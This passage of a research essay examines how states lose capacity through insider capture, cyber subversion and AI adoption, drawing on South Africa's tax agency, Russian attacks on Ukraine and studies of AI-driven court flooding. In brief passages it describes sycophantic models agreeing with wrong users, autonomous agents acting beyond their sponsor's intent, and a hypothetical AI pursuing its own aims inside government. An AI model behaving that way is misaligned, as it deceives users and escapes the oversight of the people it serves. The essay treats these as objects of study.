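The reversal began after Cyril Ramaphosa replaced Jacob Zuma as president in February 2018. Ramaphosa suspended Moyane in March and dismissed him on 1 November, according to Engineering News' *Nugent Inquiry to make further recommendations to stabilise Sars in final report*. Bain repaid its fees with interest, nearly R217 million. A new commissioner took over in 2019, and SARS re-established a centre for large businesses. But Nugent doubted that SARS would ever modernise as quickly again, because its earlier pace had depended on Hore and his team, some of whom had left.

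Massone told the inquiry that Bain might have been "used", and that the new structure would have worked if SARS had used it as intended. Moyane attended once, to object to the proceedings. A second inquiry, the State Capture Commission (2022), also found collusion between him and Bain. Neither inquiry blamed a foreign state. This was a case of capture that led to erosion. In Nugent's account, Moyane wanted control and Bain wanted fees, and the agency lost capacity as a result, whether or not either cared how much tax it collected.

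### Why subversion usually disappoints its sponsors

Two cases of severe damage don't show how often such attempts succeed. Lennart Maschmeyer argues in *The Subversive Trilemma* that they seldom do, because an intruder must find a weakness in a system that somebody else designed, get in unnoticed, learn enough to steer the system, and keep access until the damage is done. If the victim notices at any point, they can arrest the spy or repair the software.

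He concludes from this that speed, intensity and control trade off against one another. Haste leads to mistakes. A larger effect requires reaching more systems, or more sensitive ones, which raises the risk of discovery. Careful control takes time and usually means limiting the damage. An operation can do well on at most two of the three. Stuxnet, the computer virus that sabotaged Iranian centrifuges, was intense and carefully controlled, but it took five years to develop.

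Maschmeyer tested the idea on five cyber operations against Ukraine between 2014 and 2017, all of which investigators have linked to Russia. He expected Russia to have unusual advantages there, including a shared language, spies inside Ukrainian institutions and Russian technology in Ukrainian industry.

| Operation | Preparation | Effect | What limited it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election commission, 2014 | 3 months | Disrupted computers for up to 20 hours, days before the vote | Staff restored them from backups |
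| Power grid, 2015 | 19 months | Cut power to 230,000 people | Engineers switched to manual control and restored power within six hours |
| Power grid in Kyiv, 2016 | 31 months | Cut power for 75 minutes | The hackers made a basic error, and engineers knew what to do |
| NotPetya, 2017 | 6 months | Destroyed data on perhaps 500,000 computers in Ukraine and cost about 0.5% of GDP | It spread to 65 countries, including Russia |
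| BadRabbit, 2017 | 12 months | Locked computers at about 200 targets | The hackers restricted its spread, and most victims were in Russia |

Only NotPetya did measurable harm to Ukraine's economy, and Maschmeyer argues that it did so because the hackers lost control of it. The United States responded with sanctions and later charged six Russian officers. Ukraine kept moving towards the European Union, which Russia had wanted to prevent.

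Five operations are too few to establish a relationship between three variables, and some of the evidence doesn't fit the proposed trade-off well. The 2016 attack took longest to prepare and failed partly because of a simple mistake, which may have more to do with those hackers than with any general trade-off. Maschmeyer also acknowledges that none of the five operations shows what happens when an attacker prioritizes speed alone.

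A bigger limitation for studying state capacity is that Maschmeyer judges an operation by whether it helped its sponsor. NotPetya was too volatile to be much use to Russia, but Ukrainian firms and offices still lost their data. His argument is a reason for states not to rely on subversion, but it is less reassuring for their targets, because a reckless attacker can do great damage without gaining anything.

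In *Subversion*, Maschmeyer extends the argument to the Soviet campaign against the Prague Spring, the 1968 reform movement in Czechoslovakia. The KGB, the Soviet security service, sent officers posing as Westerners to infiltrate and discredit the reformers. The reforms continued, and in August the Soviet Union and its allies invaded. Infiltration was too slow for leaders who wanted the reforms stopped within months, much as bribery had become too weak for Catherine in 1767. Even so, Maschmeyer concludes that traditional methods like these are probably more versatile and effective than hacking.

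SARS looks like a counterexample to the trade-off. Moyane reshaped a large agency within about two years, damaged it deeply and kept control until the president changed. But he didn't have to break in, because the law put him in charge, and he needed secrecy mainly to conceal his dealings with Bain. The trade-off is a problem for outsiders, but it seems much weaker for someone who already has authority over the system. If so, a state should worry more about who can obtain an insider's position, and how easily, than about how clever an intruder is.

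### Healey's objections

Jason Healey, a Columbia University researcher who has worked on cyber policy in the White House, accepts that the trade-off exists. But in *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer's "Subversion Trilemma"* (2022), he argues that it applies to almost any hacking, and even to bombing raids, so it can't show that hacking is a form of subversion. He also wants to add secrecy as a fourth variable, because attackers choose how much of it they need. The Russian hackers who got into the software company SolarWinds took great care to stay hidden, whereas a Chinese group that broke into more than 30,000 email servers made little effort to hide.

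Healey's other objections concern how much harm cyber operations can do. One attack can reach many victims, as when the SolarWinds intrusion gave the attackers a way into 18,000 organisations. Many small attacks can also add up, which researchers will miss if they judge each one separately. And states may have held back so far because the stakes were low.

Maschmeyer (2022) replies in *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond* that a bomb is equally destructive whether or not the victim knows it is coming, while a hacker may be left with nothing if discovered. He treats secrecy as a precondition for subversion, so he sees no need for a fourth variable. He adds that a large effect isn't necessarily useful, and that the risk of losing control grows with the size of the effect. He thinks higher stakes would make the trade-off worse because they tempt attackers to try for more.

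NotPetya supports both men on scale, because it did little for Russia's aims but a lot of harm to Ukraine. The reply leaves out the point about accumulation, which Healey says Maschmeyer planned to take up in his book. That point may be the most important one for state capacity, which builds up and runs down over years. If a benefits office lost one working day a month to minor disruptions, no single incident would count as a success in Maschmeyer's table. Over a year, though, the office would lose nearly 5% of its working time, and its backlog would grow if it had no slack to catch up.

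### The longer record

Jill Kastner and William Wohlforth cover a longer period, from ancient Greece to the present, and also find mostly modest results. Kastner told Massari that great powers usually limit themselves to propaganda and similar methods against each other, because escalation would do them too much harm. When a strong state subverts a much weaker one, she said, "the gloves come off". Poland-Lithuania fits that pattern, since by the 1760s it had no army that could make Russia hesitate.

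In several of their examples, subversion failed or succeeded only for a while. Philip II of Spain backed plots against Elizabeth I of England, and when they failed he sent the Armada. Britain and the United States overthrew Iran's prime minister in 1953, gained a friendly government for 25 years, and have faced a hostile one since 1979. Kastner counts Otto von Bismarck's efforts in France as a success. In the 1870s the German chancellor used bribes and a press campaign to nudge the French towards keeping their republic, because he feared that a restored monarchy would endanger Germany. But she compares such efforts to a farmer's fertiliser: "you can't always tell how much it matters". Across the whole record, historians know more about exposed plots and can't easily tell what a successful one contributed.

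Kastner argues in *It's dictators, not democracies, that are vulnerable to subversion* that democracies are less susceptible to subversion than people fear. She thinks Russia's interference in the 2016 American election largely failed because its exposure led to better security. Wohlforth warns that a democracy that exaggerates the threat may damage itself by repressing innocent people as suspected agents.

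Kastner and Wohlforth mainly ask whether subversion changed a rival's policy or weakened it as a power. A state's tax office could deteriorate badly without much effect on its policy or power, at least for several years.

### Whether AI loosens the trade-off

#### Speed

AI is most likely to help with speed, because intruders spend much of their time studying systems and writing software. Timothy Neslony, who spent more than twenty years in American cyber operations, denies that the trade-off between speed, intensity and control is unavoidable. In *Cyber Operations Aren't Slow — Our Thinking Is* (2026), he attributes it to the way the United States built its cyber force. He says only a few dozen of the force's roughly 6,200 people can consistently deliver all three together, and he wants AI agents to bring some of that group's expertise to everyone else.

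If Neslony is right, Maschmeyer measured a shortage of talent that AI could relieve. But Neslony argues from experience and gives no measurements. His examples are mostly small, urgent tasks, such as locating a hostage, and he still expects attacks like Stuxnet or those on Ukraine's grid to take months or years.

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic restricted its model Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because of the model's hacking ability. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, 2026), an independent review of the public evidence, found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend. The practical gain in finding flaws was less clear. AI has therefore shortened one of the slow steps, exploiting flaws, but it would do less to speed up something like Moyane's rise at SARS, which depended on meetings, a vacancy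 and a president's decision.

#### Intensity

An attack's intensity depends partly on how many victims share a weakness. On 21 October 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language that runs an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency patches for two critical flaws. Security researchers had found the flaws in audits that used AI models, according to *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (The Next Web, 2026). Word leaked early, and the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation were among those that temporarily limited access to their sites. Five days after the patches were released, SC Media UK reported successful attacks on a researcher's decoy servers but no mass exploitation.

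The episode shows that a single flaw can have widespread effects, and that fear of an attack can interrupt services before any attack occurs. It doesn't show that AI makes large attacks succeed. AI here helped the people who wanted the flaws repaired.

#### Control

The evidence is thinnest on control. Maschmeyer's original article allowed that AI might help an attacker map networks and direct a large operation, which could keep an attack from spreading out of control as NotPetya did. But an AI agent that makes its own decisions could also do something its sponsor never intended, faster than anyone could intervene. A sponsor that wants deniability may also find it hard to supervise the agent closely without leaving traces.

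AI could increase the total damage by allowing more attempts, even if the trade-off stays as Maschmeyer describes it. Suppose that one attempt in twenty works. A sponsor that can make only five attempts will probably get nothing, while one that can make two hundred should expect about ten successes. Most would be small, but Healey thought researchers were overlooking how such successes add up.

#### Influence

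Romania's 2024 presidential election is a common example of AI in political interference, but the evidence about AI's role is weak. Călin Georgescu, an outsider friendly to Russia, unexpectedly won the first round, and in December the constitutional court annulled the election two days before the run-off. The court cited undeclared campaign money and the non-transparent use of digital technology and AI. Intelligence documents that the government published described coordinated TikTok accounts and payments to influencers. Neither the ruling nor the documents established how many votes any of this changed, or what AI contributed beyond ordinary video-recommendation algorithms. The Romanian news site Snoop later reported that a mainstream party had paid for one of the campaigns that helped Georgescu.

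The annulment harmed Romania, whoever was behind the campaign. The country had to hold the election again in May 2025, and many voters felt that judges had taken their choice away. The harm was mainly to the state's legitimacy, since it could still organise an election and count the votes. This resembles the dilemma Wohlforth describes, because ignoring real interference and overreacting to a doubtful case can both do harm.

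#### Defence

Defenders can use the same tools. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations so they could secure their software, and the PHP audits found flaws before any known attacker had used them. Maschmeyer expects AI to help defenders detect intruders, and Kastner says of technology in general that "whatever is used to subvert is also used to defend". Healey is less hopeful, because new technology has often favoured attackers and perhaps only the best-funded defenders can afford their own AI. Maschmeyer answered in 2022 that technology might shift the balance within the trade-off but was unlikely to remove it, and the evidence from 2026 does not clearly contradict him.

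Much will depend on how quickly ordinary organisations fix the flaws that AI finds. The firm whose accounting software spread NotPetya had left at least one of its servers without an update for four years. A public office in the same position would gain little from an AI system that found the flaw in an afternoon, unless somebody there had the time and authority to install the fix.

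## Theories of how AI could weaken a state

Most theories of how AI could weaken a state are about what happens to the government when officials, companies and citizens adopt AI because it is useful. They don't require anyone like Catherine II, Tom Moyane or the hackers behind NotPetya, who all wanted something from the institutions they damaged. Kulveit and colleagues, Bullock and colleagues, and Niu have each set out a version detailed enough to test each causal step, though only some of the effects they predict are losses of state capacity.

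### A state that no longer needs its citizens

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, set out how people could gradually lose influence over the economy, culture and the state. No AI system has to seize power, and each one may do exactly what its owner asks. Their argument about states runs roughly like this:

1. Governments serve their citizens partly because they need them to pay taxes, staff offices and fight.
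2. AI could provide much of the money, the administration and the force instead.
3. Governments will let it, because their rivals will, because it saves money, and because software doesn't take bribes or form factions.
4. A government that no longer needs its citizens has less reason to serve them, even if they can still vote.

Some historical evidence supports the first step. Governments that wanted skilled workers and willing soldiers paid for schools and extended political rights. According to Kulveit and colleagues, autocratic governments in South Korea and Taiwan had to invest in education, which helped bring about democracy two generations later. Even a dictator needs people in the security forces, and they can refuse orders. In August 1991 an elite KGB unit declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed.

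But being needed doesn't always help people. Landowners in Poland-Lithuania badly needed peasants' labour, and got it by tying them to the land. Being needed gives people influence only if they can withhold what they supply. Conversely, people can have influence without being needed much. Few pensioners hold public office or could fight, and most pay less tax than they did at work, but politicians court them because they vote. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability for AI agents, makes a similar point about the disempowerment thesis, predicting that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that this would be enough, because voting has never been people's only source of influence. No country has yet held elections in which hardly any voter was of economic or military use to the state, so nobody knows how long such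 elections would matter.

The closest real comparison is the rentier state, which gets most of its revenue from rents such as oil income instead of taxes on people's work. Its rulers can buy the loyalty of the army and the leading families, and citizens who pay little tax have a weaker claim to a say in government. Kulveit and colleagues expect something similar if governments come to depend on AI profits for revenue. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI use, makes the same comparison, citing Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, and says that most of their citizens live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments have spent oil money on schools, hospitals and public jobs. This makes the two countries better examples, because many of their citizens live comfortably but no citizen can vote out the ruler.

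Norway was already a democracy with a good tax office when it found oil in 1969, and it has kept both despite its oil revenue. Today's rich democracies may therefore cope better with AI revenue than the Gulf monarchies did with oil. But Norway still taxes wages heavily and staffs its government offices and army with Norwegians, so its experience doesn't show what happens when a state no longer needs its people's taxes or work.

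The rentier comparison predicts a government that stops answering to its citizens, but that government may still be strong. In the milder version of Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, crime and petty corruption fall while tax revenue rises and services improve. In the extreme version, the state has abandoned human interests but is still "highly capable and efficient by certain metrics". In Mann's terms, the state's despotic power has grown and its infrastructural power has not shrunk, so it has not been hollowed out.

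Their argument could still imply a loss of state capacity in two ways. First, a government funded by AI profits has little reason to maintain the administration needed to collect income tax. Saudi Arabia does not tax its citizens' wages, and would have to build much of that administration from scratch if its oil money ran out. Second, the government may be unable to collect the AI profits. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) models a country that imports its AI, such as the United Kingdom, and pays the profit to an American or Chinese owner as a licence fee. Such a government could lose taxes on wages without gaining a rent to replace them. This would clearly weaken it, though economic models are needed to estimate how much revenue it would lose.

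Skills also fade when people stop using them. Sahoo (2026) adds this to the disempowerment thesis in *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*, arguing that the more work a government delegates, the less its own staff can do and the harder it becomes to take the work back. Sahoo assumes that institutions lose 8% of their capacity a year, a decay rate like δ in the model of taxation by Besley and colleagues. At that rate, they would lose half in a little over eight years. Sahoo also tries rates from 3%, at which losing half would take about 23 years, to 15%, at which it would take just over four.

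Sahoo takes these rates from research on other subjects, such as the knowledge organisations lose when they outsource and the skills people lose when they rely on AI. None of the rates comes from a public office that adopted AI. One study put the loss of skills at 10–15% a month, which would exceed 70% over a year if it continued. The rates vary too widely to show how fast a tax office would decline.

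### Private actors that outgrow the rules

In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) borrow from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson the idea that liberty survives only in a "narrow corridor". The corridor lies between the absent Leviathan, a state too weak to govern its society, and the despotic Leviathan, a state too strong for its society to restrain. Bullock and colleagues think artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as people at every kind of decision, could push a country out of the corridor in either direction.

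A despotic Leviathan might use AI to watch every camera feed and punish every minor offence. In 2022 American regulators made Tesla recall driving software that rolled slowly through stop signs at empty junctions, as human drivers often do. No police force could hold human drivers to that standard without AI, but with it, police might try. This outcome resembles the one Kulveit and colleagues fear, and in both the state could still have high capacity, unlike the absent Leviathan, which has lost the ability to govern.

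A state starts to become an absent Leviathan when private actors adopt AI faster than the government does. Hammond had already described this in the Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan* (2023), a series of essays about the United States. One reason is that some laws restrain governments but not companies. For instance, if AI made nearly perfect lie detection possible, the Fifth Amendment would still protect a suspect who refused to take the test, but an employer could film a job interview and run the software without telling anyone. Another reason, according to *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026), is that public institutions often lack the technical knowledge, infrastructure and money to use AI well.

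AI could let companies and individuals do more things, in more complicated ways, than officials can follow. Bullock and colleagues imagine AI designing intricate financial structures and false identities, and billions of AI agents acting for their users. The volume of activity alone could make society harder for the state to understand, even if nobody were hiding anything. People who found the courts too slow and the inspectors absent would turn to private arbitrators, private guards and platforms that vouch for products. Public offices would then lose users and political support, and fall further behind.

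In a later part of the Foundation for American Innovation series, Hammond describes where this might lead by 2032 to 2035. In his scenario, AI-assisted lawsuits overwhelm the courts and push civil cases into private arbitration. AI accountants make tax returns so convoluted that audits collapse, and regulators can enforce only a small fraction of the rules they are responsible for. He presents this as informed speculation about a government that hardly changes, so it illustrates the mechanism but adds no evidence for it.

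There is reasonable evidence that governments are slow to adopt AI. The US government's inventory of its AI uses, begun in 2023, listed more than a thousand. Bullock and colleagues found that most of these gathered data, simplified it or supported a human decision, and that none were agents completing varied and complex tasks alone. They also describe a tax department that tested software for detecting fraudulent firms. Inspectors confirmed that the firms it flagged did not exist, but the department had no clear procedure for acting on the results, so it followed up late or inconsistently.

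It is less clear that slow adoption weakens a state. Hammond's small-scale example is ride-hailing. In about five years, taxis' share of trips in markets like New York City fell from roughly 90% to 10%, and he says governance of the market moved from a public commission to private platforms. But Uber's drivers in New York still needed licences from that commission. After falling behind for several years, the city regained much of its control, partly by using data that the new technology produced. In 2018 it capped the number of ride-hailing cars and approved a minimum rate of pay, which it calculates from the companies' trip records.

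Hammond's essays give another reason for doubt, citing research on the United States between 1817 and 1905. It found that railways and the telegraph helped the federal bureaucracy grow because they let politicians monitor officials far from the capital. The state grew even though businesses also adopted those technologies eagerly.

A theory that allows for a state becoming either too powerful or too weak is also hard to disprove. Both could happen in one country, with police who can monitor almost everyone and a medicines regulator that can't clear its backlog. It would be easier to test the narrower claim that enforcement weakens most where the people an office regulates have adopted AI much faster than the office has, excluding cases where the state chose to regulate less.

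### The Chancellor Trap

Power can also shift inside an office that has adopted AI successfully. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) separates the right to decide from the practical power to govern, which depends on handling information. A minister who receives hundreds of files a day relies on whoever selects them, puts them in order and drafts the replies. The minister can approve a draft with a signature, but would have to repeat most of the work to check it properly. This creates a "verification gap" between what the minister signs and what the minister can check. As the gap widens, practical power moves to whoever prepares the files, though the minister's legal authority stays the same. Niu illustrates this with three episodes from Chinese history.

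In 207 BC the Qin chancellor Zhao Gao brought a deer to court and called it a horse. Some officials agreed, some kept quiet, and some said it was a deer. Zhao Gao later prosecuted the last group, and after that nobody dared to contradict him. Niu compares this to training chatbots on human ratings. If raters prefer agreeable answers, the model learns to agree with users who are wrong, a fault called sycophancy. The comparison is rather loose, because the Qin officials knew the truth and hid it out of fear of Zhao Gao, who was planning to revolt. A sycophantic model's answers repeat what its users already believe, and this need not benefit a third party.

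The Tang case concerns the order in which a ruler receives reports. After the An Lushan rebellion of 755 to 763, emperors needed to reach their generals faster than the civil service could manage, so they sent orders through palace eunuchs. The eunuchs gradually came to decide which reports reached the emperor first. They could sometimes influence a decision without forging anything, because a report of famine that arrived after the emperor had approved a campaign was too late to affect the decision.

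The AI counterpart is retrieval, in which software searches a large store of documents and passes only a few to the model that writes the summary. The official who reads the summary can't see what the search left out. But Tang eunuchs also commanded the main palace army, and several emperors owed them the throne. Control of documents alone may therefore bring less power than the Tang example suggests.

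The Ming case is the closest to a modern office. The first Ming emperor abolished the post of chief minister in 1380 to rule directly, which left him to answer all the paperwork himself. Later emperors had grand secretaries attach a slip with a suggested reply to each document, and usually approved the suggestion in red ink. AI now writes similar drafts, which can be fluent but wrong. In the American case *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a lawyer filed a brief citing precedents that ChatGPT had invented. Niu blames the workflow more than the lawyer, because looking up every citation takes far more effort than accepting a polished text.

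But Ming emperors could take the power back. After the dominant grand secretary Zhang Juzheng died in 1582, the emperor stripped him of his titles and seized his family's property. A minister could stop using drafting software just as suddenly, but would need staff who still knew how to write the drafts.

Only the Qin episode clearly involved a failing state. Zhao Gao had also told the emperor that the rebels in the east were minor bandits, and the dynasty fell soon after the incident with the deer. The Ming government, by contrast, relied on drafted replies for about two centuries. When a secretariat takes over decisions, someone has captured the state, but the state may still work well. State capacity declines when the secretariat also hides failures, because the government then has no reason to correct them.

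### Hidden failures or fewer failures

Niu tests a version of this claim on ten rich democracies from 2016 to 2024. If digital administration absorbs failures without public notice, countries that put more public services online should have fewer publicly recorded AI failures. Niu uses the AI Incident Database, which relies on press reports and other public sources. For each country and year, Niu checks whether the database lists any incident and compares this with the country's score the year before on a United Nations index of online public services. Niu compares each country with itself over time, so lasting differences between countries, such as a more active press, can't explain the result.

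As Niu expected, a higher index score went with a lower chance of a recorded incident, by about ten percentage points for each 0.1 on the 0-to-1 scale. With only ten countries, the result is statistically significant at the 10% level but not at the usual 5%. Another statistical model just passes the 5% threshold, but it can use only the six countries that had some years with an incident and some without, which leaves 48 observations. The index had no detectable relationship with the number of incidents per head. Niu calls the exercise a plausibility probe and doesn't claim to have shown cause and effect.

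Even that may overstate the evidence, because the database also lists failures of private AI, such as self-driving car crashes, which a ministry could hardly absorb into its procedures. The United Nations publishes its index only every two years, so eight years of data contain about four readings for each country.

Another, simpler explanation is that well-run digital governments make fewer mistakes. Niu accepts that the data can't rule this out, since a bureaucracy that hides its failures and one that has none would leave the same public record. Niu responds by pointing to scandals that went on for years in two countries with very advanced digital services. The Dutch tax authority used an algorithm that counted dual nationality as a sign of possible childcare benefit fraud, and then pursued innocent families for money. Australia's Robodebt scheme automatically sent debt notices to welfare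 recipients and left them to prove that they owed nothing.

These scandals show that harm can build up under a modern administration, but they are weaker examples of hidden failure. Australians complained publicly about Robodebt soon after it expanded in 2016, and a tribunal member ruled in 2017 that debts of this kind had no legal basis, but the government continued the scheme until 2019. Ministers had plenty of warning and didn't act, which is a different problem from a verification gap. Finding out whether there are hidden failures would require re-examining a random sample of decisions that nobody had complained about.

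### Lee's model without an army

Each part of Melissa Lee's model of subversion (sponsor, motive, proxy and territory) has a possible counterpart in a government that uses AI.

Territory is the easiest part of Lee's theory to apply to AI. A government office that depends on an AI supplier can lose control of a function, such as deciding benefit claims, even though the supplier takes no territory. The equivalent of Lee's ungoverned space would be decisions that no official can make, check or reverse.

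The idea of a proxy is harder to apply to AI because Lee's proxies are insurgents. However, the Irregular Warfare Center, an American defence institution, notes that states routinely exploit many other kinds of organisation and that researchers have concentrated on the violent ones. A software company, one of its employees or an AI agent could also be a proxy. The big difference is that the government signs a contract with this proxy and gives it a password instead of fighting it, so the proxy has the kind of lawful access that Moyane and Bain had at the South African Revenue Service.

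Who the sponsor is, and what it wants, depends on the cause of the erosion:

| Cause | Sponsor | Proxy | Motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile state | The rival government | A supplier, an insider or AI agents | A serious clash over policy |
| Company or domestic faction | The company or faction | Its software and staff inside the office | Fees, weaker rules or control |
| AI system with its own aims | None | None, since the system acts for itself | Whatever goal its training produced |
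| No culprit | None | None | Many separate wishes to save time and money |

Lee's model applies to hostile states almost unchanged. A government could ask which states have a serious quarrel with it and which of its suppliers or systems those states could reach. The model only partly fits companies. Singh and Reuel (2025), in *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*, describe AI companies and states as strengthening each other in some ways and weakening each other in others, and say it is unclear whether companies that undermine states intend to. Most companies have no reason to want a weak state, because they need courts to enforce their contracts. The British East India Company, which had a private army and collected taxes, was one exception.

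An AI system with its own aims would have no sponsor for diplomats to threaten. It would also need its own way to keep its access, which a human proxy gets from its sponsor. This case remains hypothetical, and Lee's evidence does not show how likely it is.

The model explains almost nothing when there is no culprit. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that worry about AI in the wrong hands is misplaced, because AI is changing all states from within as companies such as Palantir move into health, tax and defence departments. That goes too far, since a hostile state flooding an office with false claims would be a real problem with its own remedy. But the paper is right that a government could search for a culprit for years and find only a series of sensible purchases.

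Some features of subversion do apply to AI. A government that relies on AI has delegated work it can't fully supervise, much as a sponsor delegates to rebels who have their own aims. When a company or foreign agency is deliberately causing the harm, it can deny this by blaming a software fault. Subversion through either rebels or AI is also cheap, although with AI the victim often pays for the access.

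Late detection may be the feature of foreign interference that best carries over to AI. Lee told Princeton University that outside influence in places like Georgia can be "more insidious" once the violence ends, and software causes no violence in the first place. Chicago Policy Review adds that states that respond to foreign interference are unlikely to recover the authority they have lost. That may not hold for AI, because in Lee's cases an armed group blocks recovery, whereas an office that has lost a function mainly needs money, time and people who know the work to regain it.

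Armed groups play no part when AI weakens a state without open conflict, and neither does a rival's intent, unless a hostile state is involved. Without a rival, the decline is easier to stop in one respect. If a government breaks its habit of cutting training budgets, for example, no opponent will look for another way to weaken it. But the government also can't use the threat of retaliation, which can restrain a rival, because no one is planning the decline.

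Where the damage occurs could help show whether it was intended. If subversion were the main cause, the damage should be concentrated in offices whose suppliers answer to a hostile state or another opponent of the government. If nobody intended it, the damage should be worst in the offices that cut the most staff after buying AI, regardless of who supplied it.

### Whether AI only speeds up an existing decline

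Critics also argue, against all of these theories, that institutions were already declining before AI arrived and that AI only speeds up the decline. The theories mostly assume that institutions worked fairly well until then, which Kulveit and colleagues list among their core claims. The American tax agency audited about 0.9% of individual returns for 2010 and 0.25% for 2019, mainly because Congress had cut its funding and it had lost staff. The share of American adults in the lowest band of literacy rose from 19% in 2017 to 28% in 2023, which probably made forms and appeals harder to handle. Chatbots came too late to explain much of either change.

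The objection is strongest against anyone who blames AI for a backlog that was already growing in 2015. It also affects the choice of remedy, because an office that is short of inspectors will still be short of them if it removes its AI. But some of the evidence people cite for an earlier decline concerns whom the government answers to rather than its capacity. For example, the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page studied 1,779 American policy questions from 1981 to 2002 and found that the wealthy and organised interests usually prevailed over the majority.

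Even if AI only speeds up an existing decline, the effect can be large. If an office were already losing 3% of its capacity a year and AI raised the loss to 8%, the office would lose half its capacity in about eight years instead of 23. Most of the officials who remember the old way of working might still be there to teach it after eight years, but many would have retired after 23 with or without AI. AI could equally slow the decline by helping a depleted office keep up with its work. To find out which is happening, researchers would need records that begin before the office adopted AI, and a similar office that adopted it later or not at all for comparison.

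## Records of AI-written requests and lost expertise in public offices

Few offices have records good enough for such a comparison. Most do count the claims, complaints and appeals they receive, and in many places those counts have recently risen sharply. Officials often blame chatbots, which can turn a grievance into a formal legal letter in about a minute. Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) call this agentic flooding in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*. They define it as a surge in the number or complexity of requests, caused by AI agents, that puts a service under substantial strain. They count ordinary chatbots that can search the web as agents.

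AI can increase both the number of requests an office receives and the work each one takes. A chatbot may tell someone about a benefit they had never heard of, leading to a claim they would not otherwise have made. Someone who would have written two pages anyway may instead send forty, with citations that a clerk has to look up. A limit on the number of requests would not reduce the time needed to process each one.

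### How the researchers found 84 cases

Schmitz and colleagues searched 13 areas of government in 12 countries for services that AI might be flooding with requests. A language model proposed 2,288 candidates, models then looked for evidence on nearly all of them, and one of the researchers checked the results. The models cost about $200 to run. A service counted as a case if AI could plausibly have made requests easier to write, there was evidence that demand had changed, and an official or a reputable outside source blamed AI for the change. Eighty-four services in 11 countries met these criteria, and government officials had blamed AI in 58 of them.

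Requests had become harder in 76 of the 84 cases, more numerous in 50, and both in 42. People nearly always had a chatbot write the text and then submitted it themselves. The researchers saw no sign yet of agents working through government websites on their own, but this may change quickly because the best agents can now do most routine office work in a browser. Most users seemed to act in good faith. Exceptions included Brazilians who claimed disability benefit with fake medical certificates, and organised groups in the United States that challenged other people's voter registrations in bulk.

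None of this proves that AI caused the surges. Only 25 of the cases have yearly figures, and some of those figures began to rise before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Schmitz and colleagues make no causal claim, but they argue that any other explanation would require many officials to have made the same mistake independently. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because officials read the same news and go to the same conferences, and the head of an office with a growing backlog has a reason to prefer an outside cause. The method could also miss real cases, because a short answer in a form field looks much the same whether a person or AI wrote it.

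In their view, the most exposed services are those where a successful request is worth money and a difficult procedure used to keep people away, such as courts and tax offices. The worst cases they cite include objections to property valuations in the Netherlands and civil claims in Britain and South Korea. A service is safer if requests are naturally limited, for example to one tax return per person per year.

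### Counts from courts and complaints offices

Germany's social courts, which hear disputes about benefits, pensions and health insurance, are easy to flood with submissions because claimants pay no court fees and need no lawyer, and judges must examine whatever they send. Some submissions in the German case that Schmitz and colleagues describe ran to more than 4,000 pages.

New cases at the social court in Duisburg, Germany, rose by 13% in 2025, according to Sozialgericht Duisburg's *Pressebericht 2025* (2026). Urgent applications, which ask for a provisional ruling while the main case waits, rose by 53%, from 705 to 1,080. The court thinks AI explains much of this. The rise came in the second half of the year, many applicants had no lawyer, and judges kept finding very long texts that relied on invented rulings.

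The same document contains other explanations. A regional authority had changed how it approves assistants for children in nurseries, and most of the resulting disputes were urgent applications. The court also completed 8% fewer cases than in 2024, but this may owe more to staffing than to chatbots. It had 6% fewer judges after adjusting for part-time work, and each judge completed only about 2% fewer cases. The average length of a lawsuit fell from 14.8 months to 13.65.

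The state of Hesse had a bigger rise, from 17,067 new cases in 2024 to 20,330 in 2025, with no extra posts for judges. In *Die hessische Sozialgerichtsbarkeit 2025/2026* (2026), the Hessisches Landessozialgericht blames AI mainly for making cases longer. It attributes the number of cases to a weak economy and rising living costs, and expects benefit reforms to add more.

Hesse's courts received 27,879 cases in 2018, more than in 2025, largely because health insurers rushed to sue hospitals before a new law cut the time they had to reclaim money. Without the health insurance cases, the totals for 2018 and 2025 are almost equal, at about 17,200 each. In North Rhine-Westphalia, lawsuits rose by 9% to 66,308 in 2025, according to JM NRW's *Geschäftsentwicklung der Klagen vor den Sozialgerichten* (2026), but this was also below the 2018 total of 89,384.

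In the first quarter of 2026, Hesse received 46% more cases than a year earlier. If that pace lasted all year, its courts would receive about 24,600 cases, compared with the 19,851 they completed in 2025. Across Germany, urgent applications against job centres, the offices that pay basic support to jobseekers, were 125% higher from January to July than in the same months of 2025. *Zwischen Ebbe und Flut* (Sell, 2026) takes this figure from three groups that advise or represent claimants, one of which blames increasingly harsh decisions by job centres. A new benefits law took effect only on 1 July, so it can't explain much of the increase. Harsher decisions under the old law might explain more, and AI could add to their effect, since people whose payments have stopped have a reason to go to court and a chatbot makes it easier.

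Comparing applicants who have lawyers with applicants who don't could help separate these causes. If hardship were driving the surge, both groups should grow. Schmitz and colleagues cite research by Shah and Levy that found a "dramatic increase" since 2022 in the share and length of US federal cases brought by people without lawyers. That fits the AI explanation better, though lawyers use AI too. Germany has hardly any data. When members of parliament asked about courts other than the social courts, the government replied that it had no concrete findings of a current rise in AI-written filings (Bundestag 2026), which may only mean that nobody is counting them.

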